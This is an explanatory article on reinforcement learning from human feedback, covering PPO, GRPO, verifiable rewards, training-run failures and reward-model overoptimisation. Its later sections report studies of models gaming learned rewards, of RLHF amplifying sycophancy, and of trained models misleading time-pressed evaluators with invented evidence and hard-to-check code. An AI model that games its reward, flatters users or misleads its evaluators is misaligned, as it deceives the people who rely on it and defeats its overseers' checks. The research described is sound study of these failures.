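# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: training instability, reward shortcuts and sparse-reward collapse

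## How a language model is trained against a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a second network trained on people's judgements scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text. In 2022 OpenAI used it to fine-tune GPT-3 on the whole range of requests customers sent, and called the result InstructGPT. A later variant replaces the second network with a program, such as a unit test or an answer check.

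A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. In reinforcement learning, this rule for choosing the next move is called a *policy*, the text so far is the state, and the chosen token is the action. An answer sampled for training is called a *rollout*.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

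Most later work starts from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the resulting model later serves as the *reference model*. The loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass over the data, but the team ran 16 passes because the longer training still raised both human ratings and reward-model scores.

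In the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The *reward model* is a copy of the imitation model whose output layer gives a single number instead of token probabilities. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

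$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

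The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing and the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. They also found that the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data when they shuffled all the pairs together, so they kept the pairs from each prompt in the same batch.

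The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would, but it still predicts more than a quarter of individual comparisons incorrectly. The third step strongly optimises the language model to increase the reward model's score.

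In the third step, the team trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels. People preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. The training lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-word training into the PPO updates.

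### One round of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and video games. Applied to a language model, a round begins when the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each of them. The training program then subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference model. The measure of straying is the *KL divergence*, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

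$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as $p$ puts weight on things that $q$ considers unlikely. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so the program uses the logarithm for the one answer it has sampled. The quantity that training maximises becomes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

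where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the price of straying. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model costs $2.3\beta$. Ouyang and colleagues added the term to hold back overoptimisation of the reward model. In PPO the program charges the penalty token by token, while the reward model's score arrives only at the last token.

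Next comes the question of which way to move the parameters. Nobody can differentiate a human preference or a unit test with respect to the weights of a language model. The *policy gradient* gets round this with an identity from calculus, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average over samples. The reward then enters only as a number that multiplies something differentiable:

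$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes token $a_t$ more likely after the text $s_t$. The second, $\hat A_t$, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Using the raw reward instead would give the same gradient on average, because subtracting a baseline that depends only on the text so far doesn't change the average. But the estimate would be far noisier. If every answer to an easy prompt scores between 8 and 9, raw rewards push up the probability of all of them, and only the small differences between these pushes indicate which answers are better.

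Sampling is expensive, so PPO takes several updates from each batch. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives one to four as common practice. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, and a correction becomes necessary. This is the *probability ratio*, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

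$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

It starts at 1 and drifts as updates accumulate. Left alone, an optimiser will push some ratios very far, on the strength of samples that say less and less about the current policy. PPO therefore maximises a clipped objective, with $\epsilon$ typically around 0.2:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

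The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer edge. What this does depends on the sign of the advantage and on where the ratio stands. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it:

| Advantage | Ratio | Token's probability now | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | up to 1.2 | up to 0.12 | makes the token more likely |
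| Positive | above 1.2 | above 0.12 | none: the gradient is zero |
| Negative | 0.8 or more | 0.08 or more | makes the token less likely |
| Negative | below 0.8 | below 0.08 | none: the gradient is zero |

The clip removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. If a good token has become less likely, for example because of updates for other tokens, its gradient still pushes its probability back up. Because all tokens share the same parameters, updates for other tokens can also move a clipped token's ratio further outside the band. Nothing limits the ratio of a bad token that has become more likely. The push to make it less likely grows in proportion to the ratio, so it is five times as strong at a ratio of 5 as at a ratio of 1.

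The clip compares the policy with itself a few updates ago, while the KL penalty compares it with the frozen reference model. The policy can therefore move very far from the reference model in small steps that the clip permits.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and 0.74 for the best version that used a KL penalty instead. With neither, the average was −0.39, though it was negative only because of one task, half-cheetah. These results are good evidence that reusing samples without a limit is dangerous. Because the policies were small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, the results are rather weak evidence about the right $\epsilon$ for a model with billions of parameters.

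### Estimating the advantage

PPO computes its advantages using a *value model*, also called the critic, which predicts the remaining reward from the answer so far. This is another network, usually a copy of the language model, though Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from the reward model's weights. Training minimizes the squared error between the value model's predictions and the rewards actually received.

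With a prediction $V(s_t)$ at every position, each token can get a score of its own. If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after a token, that token looks good by 0.3. Generalised advantage estimation, which dates from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up these changes from the token to the end of the answer, giving less weight to the distant ones:

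$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. According to Lambert, nearly all RLHF code sets it to 1, since the reward applies to the answer as a whole and there is no reason to favour one end of it. The other factor, $\lambda$, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer of three tokens receives a reward of 0, and the critic's predictions before the three tokens were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The changes from each prediction to the next, and from the last prediction to the reward, are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.3. At $\lambda = 0$ the first token is credited only with its own change of +0.3 and becomes more likely, although the answer failed. At $\lambda = 1$ it is credited with the sum of all three changes, −0.5, which equals the final reward minus the first prediction. Raising $\lambda$ therefore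 reduces the effect of the critic's errors but increases the effect of chance in a single sampled answer.

The critic takes up a great deal of memory, and it is hard to fit. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out, usually only the last token of an answer has a reward, so the value of every earlier position has to be inferred from one number at the end. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without a critic. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the average of their rewards serves as the baseline:

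$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Say the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and one is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. With two right answers the figures would be +1 and −1, and with three +0.58 and −1.73, so a rare success gets the largest push up and a rare failure the largest push down. (If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.)

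Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so if a right answer contains a blunder and its correction, training reinforces both at +1.73, whereas a good critic would have distinguished between them. Dividing by the standard deviation is also debatable because it enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all or nearly none of the answers are right. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for that reason, which would leave advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the example. Lambert notes the drawback that this also gives less weight to the hardest prompts, where a single right answer may be the most useful one in the batch.

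### Rewards that a program computes

GRPO became popular together with *verifiable rewards*. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which a verifier compares the model's answer with the known solution and returns 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier can be a set of unit tests.

Learned reward models and answer checks fail in different ways. A learned reward model estimates what its labellers would prefer, and it scores any text, including text unlike anything they compared. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and some of those score high only because the estimate is wrong. An answer check isn't limited to text like what labellers compared, and its verdict on a given answer stays the same throughout training. However, it covers only what its author thought to check. A correct final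 number reached by bad reasoning gets full marks, as does a program that passes the supplied tests but fails on everything else. An answer check is also coarser, because it gives zero to both a poor answer and a worse one, while a reward model can rank them. For many requests, such as a story about a bear at the beach, no program can mark the answer right or wrong. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data.

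The change of reward has also weakened the constraint that keeps the trained model close to the reference model. GRPO as DeepSeek published it keeps a KL penalty, but as a separate term in the objective, whereas PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward. Lambert reports that many implementations for reasoning now turn the penalty off. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, is one example.

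### Practice in late 2026

Reinforcement learning used to be a short finishing stage. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, it took 0.14 million GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.66 million spent on pretraining (the initial training on text). Lambert (2026) compares R1 with two recent models in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December. Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, used about 7.1 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and under 4.1 million for pretraining. For Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining is around four to one, though Lambert had to estimate the number of pretraining chips. GPU-hours somewhat overstate reinforcement learning's share of compute, because much of the time goes on sampling, which does less arithmetic per hour. A chart by the research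 firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, shows post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, rising from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, though the later quarters are estimates.

Reinforcement learning gives models abilities that pretraining does not. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the things Anthropic's models learn at this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Further rounds can still improve a model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that another round added five to six points on many benchmarks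 to Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding.

Much of this work uses descendants of PPO. Besides GRPO, they include GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token, and CISPO, which caps the ratio used to weight each token but keeps every token's gradient. Both come from organisations that train very large mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network and per-token ratios tend to fluctuate. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models by reinforcement learning and then distil them into one. Lambert calls reinforcement learning at the frontier "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem".

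GRPO is the usual choice for reasoning tasks, so much of the evidence about training failures comes from GRPO runs, and PPO users have to judge which findings apply to them. Both methods use the same probability ratio and clip, so findings about how clipping affects rare tokens, or about samples from an outdated policy, should hold for PPO unless there is a specific reason they wouldn't. Findings that depend on how GRPO computes its advantages, such as the effect of group size or of dividing by the standard deviation, have no direct counterpart in PPO. PPO can also run into trouble when its critic is wrong, a problem GRPO doesn't have because it uses no critic. GSPO and CISPO change the ratio or the clip itself, so their results transfer to PPO less readily than those from plain GRPO.

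### Overoptimisation, stall and collapse

People use "failed" to describe training runs with quite different problems. In *overoptimisation*, the proxy reward (the score that training maximises) keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving or started to get worse. Often the model has found a *reward shortcut*, a way of earning the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In a *stall*, the model stays as it was because the rewards give no usable gradient. In a *collapse*, the quality or variety of the answers falls and does not recover with further training. A stalled run needs easier prompts or a more informative reward. After a collapse, the usual remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. With overoptimisation, more training makes the answers worse even though the rising proxy reward suggests that the run is going well.

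Engineers follow a run through a handful of curves. Reward and KL divergence from the reference model are the first two. The third is *entropy*, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is 0.69 when the choice is between two equally likely tokens and zero when one token is certain. The other two quantities are the average answer length and the gradient norm, which is the size of the gradient used in an update, measured across all parameters.

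A stall is the easiest to recognize. The reward stays flat near its floor, the KL divergence stays close to zero, and the gradient norm is small if nearly every advantage is zero. A flat reward near the ceiling, by contrast, means that the prompts have become too easy. Collapse can be slow or sudden. In a slow collapse, entropy falls towards zero and the answers to a prompt become more alike. The reward may well keep rising for a while, since always giving one decent answer scores better than trying several. In a sudden collapse, the gradient norm spikes, the KL divergence jumps, and the reward drops as the text degenerates. Answer length can give an early warning. If answers start to run into the length limit, the reward model has to score fragments, which were not in its training data, and Lambert describes the scores becoming unpredictable as a result. The standard fix is to score only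 answers that end properly and give the others a fixed penalty.

Overoptimisation is the one failure that these curves cannot identify, because a successful run also shows rising reward, rising KL divergence and an ordinary gradient norm. Telling the two apart requires a measurement that was not used in training, such as fresh human ratings or a held-out test. Some programs plot the score alone as the reward, while others plot the score minus the KL penalty. In the second case, the line may stay flat while the score climbs steeply, because the penalty grows just as fast as the policy moves away from the reference model.

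## What happens when a learned reward is pushed too far

A reward model's accuracy, about 70% for InstructGPT, measures how well it ranks answers like those its labellers compared. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such answers and towards whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model overrates an answer that the policy writes once in fifty attempts, the error hardly affects the measured accuracy, but training can make that answer the usual one.

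*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one prompt. The policy starts out writing a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. If only the bad answer has the feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. This reward correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, because nearly all of those pairs consist of the good answer and the mediocre one.

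The policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty has a simple form. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A lower $\beta$ therefore means more optimisation:

| | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
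| $\beta = 0.1$ | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Optimising against a learned reward mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones at first. If the optimisation is pushed too far, it starts replacing good answers with bad ones, even though the average learned reward keeps rising.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring this in a real language model requires knowing the true quality of its answers at many stages of training, and collecting enough human ratings for that would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model in place of human raters. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller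 proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and used the gold model only to score the results.

They optimised using either PPO with the KL penalty switched off or *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n does not change the model's parameters, but the answers it keeps have a different distribution from the original one. The KL divergence between the two is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 when $n = 1{,}000$.

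With both methods the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies (this $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy). Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The score is zero for the initial policy.

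The PPO curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and its height there is $\beta d$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, $\log d = 1.5$ and $d = 4.48$, so the peak is at a KL divergence of 20, with a gain of 0.90. The gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of 148, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training. Because $d$ at the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a modest improvement in the proxy moves the peak a long way. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.15 moves it to a KL divergence of 106, with a gain of 1.55. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak gain is 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

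Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ before running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the formula still predicted the scores well. The PPO formula is less well supported, and it cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies did better. For PPO, $\alpha$ hardly changed with proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were scarcely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same 2,000 did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less than a smaller one, but it peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for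 one method may not be safe for the other.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected quality of an answer then rises in a straight line with its proxy score, with slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality. This effect makes the gain smaller but never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better among the comparisons, a proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length at which more text stops helping.

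The gold model also makes errors. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy ranked "A sponge" highest of 10 answers, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. The proxy's top answer of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold model scored at −0.34. But its top answer of 30,000, an explanation of potholes, got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its gold model. It does not measure the gap between a labeller's choices and what people want, and Gao and colleagues call this omission its main limitation.

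### Later tests of the curve

The fall also occurs when the labels come from people. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons and found that PPO raised the training reward while the score from a larger reward model fell. The same pattern appears in direct preference optimisation and related methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the PPO formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

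Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

More optimisation helps up to about $K = \log M$, after which the labels have no more information to use. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful range of $K$ by only 2.3. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. By the formula, that 500-fold increase should raise the ceiling by about 40%, ignoring constants.

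For Aouad and colleagues' smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment is much better evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root. The formula also describes a ceiling and has no term for the decline beyond it. They selected or reweighted up to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt instead of training a policy, which for best-of-n means a KL divergence of at most 8. PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently, so $\log M$ is not a suitable stopping point for a PPO run.

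### What the exploited errors look like

In one of the earliest cases, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human labels for each. The trained models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers still preferred these summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

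The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 of the copying model's Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. They also suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was quick. The reward model may have predicted its labellers quite well, but the labels themselves rewarded the wrong thing. A gold-model experiment can't show this problem.

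Length is the most thoroughly studied error. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with three sets of comparisons: WebGPT (general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, with machine-made labels). To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of simulated judges compared the results with the model before PPO:

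| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after ordinary PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 answers without PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the reward gain came from longer answers. The win rates are harder to interpret, since the judges may favour long answers too. But the judges can't have considered only length, because on WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than an answer from length-only PPO, yet it won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to use description to make its answers longer. The experiment shows that these rewards,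 learned from tens of thousands of comparisons, achieved almost nothing that a target length couldn't, though it doesn't show that longer answers are worse.

Other errors are more idiosyncratic. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant that began to format about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the preferred answers in the comparisons were lists, the same share as among the rejected ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies.

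Flattery, or *sycophancy*, starts from a real tendency in the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing comparisons in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's own views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how training magnifies such a tendency. To first order, agreement with the user increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others under the starting policy. The formula for the optimal policy gives the size of the effect. Suppose 30% of answers agree with the user and the reward model scores them 0.5 higher, which corresponds to a rater preferring agreement 62% of the time. If nothing else affects the score, the optimal policy agrees 41% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes requiring that agreement not rise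 above its starting level and choosing the policy that meets this condition while staying closest to the one ordinary training would produce.

The most worrying errors are those that people share with the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for judging correctly. For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on judgements of this particular task and another on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, which imitated what evaluators had checked in a pilot study. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points.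 Evaluators also accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, so PPO itself didn't cause the problem. More time or better tools might have helped the evaluators. But fresh human ratings, the obvious check for overoptimisation, can share the reward's errors when raters are rushed.

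### Averaging several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models should help if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with 25 reward models for each task and size, made from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, had nearly identical accuracies on held-out comparisons of summaries, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners among 16 answers more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run shared more errors.

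In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of comparisons. Averaging five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from separate runs raised it to 90%. With PPO, ensembles from separate pretraining runs were also the least likely to show a falling score under a larger judge model. However, that judge was trained on the same preference comparisons as the reward models, and judging with an independent language model revealed more overoptimisation.

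All five members shared the remaining failures. The ensemble's policy wrote as many lists as the policies of most individual members, and its summaries doubled in length. Averaging $k$ models divides the variance of their independent errors by $k$ but leaves any shared error unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for training. If the members share a bias, a growing ensemble converges on the policy that is optimal for the biased average. Five separate pretraining runs require a lot of compute for a partial remedy, and ensembles from a single run require less but lose part of the benefit.

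### Fresh labels, length corrections and larger reward models

Labelling the policy's new answers addresses the change of distribution directly. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model on newly labelled summaries 19 times during PPO. Labellers preferred the resulting model to one trained with the same number of labels, all collected beforehand, in 64% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 65% for news (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully, fresh labels made no difference. Continuous labelling also made quality control harder, and the team did not notice in time that labellers favoured copied text. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead.

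Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the gold score would be $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single reward model throughout. With the coefficients used above, four steps would raise the gain at $d = 4.48$ from 0.90 to 2.14. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that each step starts from the policy the previous one produced.

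Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even far from the starting policy. The best method pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. Pooling also meant more labels, but using only the newest ones helped too, so part of the gain must come from the labels being new. Starting each round from the previous policy, as Gao and colleagues had assumed, worked badly. Those policies had already passed their peak in the first round, and their average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Stopping each round earlier might have avoided this. Even with the best method, the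 gains flattened after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

Correcting a learned reward for length leaves its other errors open to exploitation. Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between reward and length, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly moved. Augmenting the training data worked better, cutting the WebGPT correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. Changes to PPO itself, including a larger KL penalty, produced shorter answers but also lower rewards. With a hand-written length penalty, the reward did not rise at all on two of the three datasets. For direct preference methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that a length correction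 did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Using a larger reward model has helped most consistently. Gao and colleagues measured a falling $\beta$ as reward models grew, and Wolf and colleagues found that reward models with 160 million parameters beat those with 70 million throughout, with the biggest improvement for ensembles. All these models are very small by current standards. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the disagreement between separately pretrained models persisted up to 3 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone won't remove the problem.

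### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways that choosing a reward model by its benchmark accuracy can go wrong. First, accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, which makes the gradient small and training very slow. Second, benchmarks mostly contain answers from models other than the policy being trained.

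They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, with a stronger reward model supplying the labels. They also built a perfectly accurate reward by squeezing that stronger model's scores together without changing their order. Four of the resulting rewards show the contrast (all are on a common scale, so their variances are comparable):

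| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Razin and colleagues used each reward to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The perfectly ordered reward raised true quality more slowly than less accurate ones. Early on, training on one of the learned proxies improved true quality more than training on the true reward. Across all seven rewards on UltraFeedback, the gain in true quality after one pass over the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The negative correlation is no reason to prefer inaccurate rewards, because there were only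 seven rewards and one was designed to demonstrate the effect.

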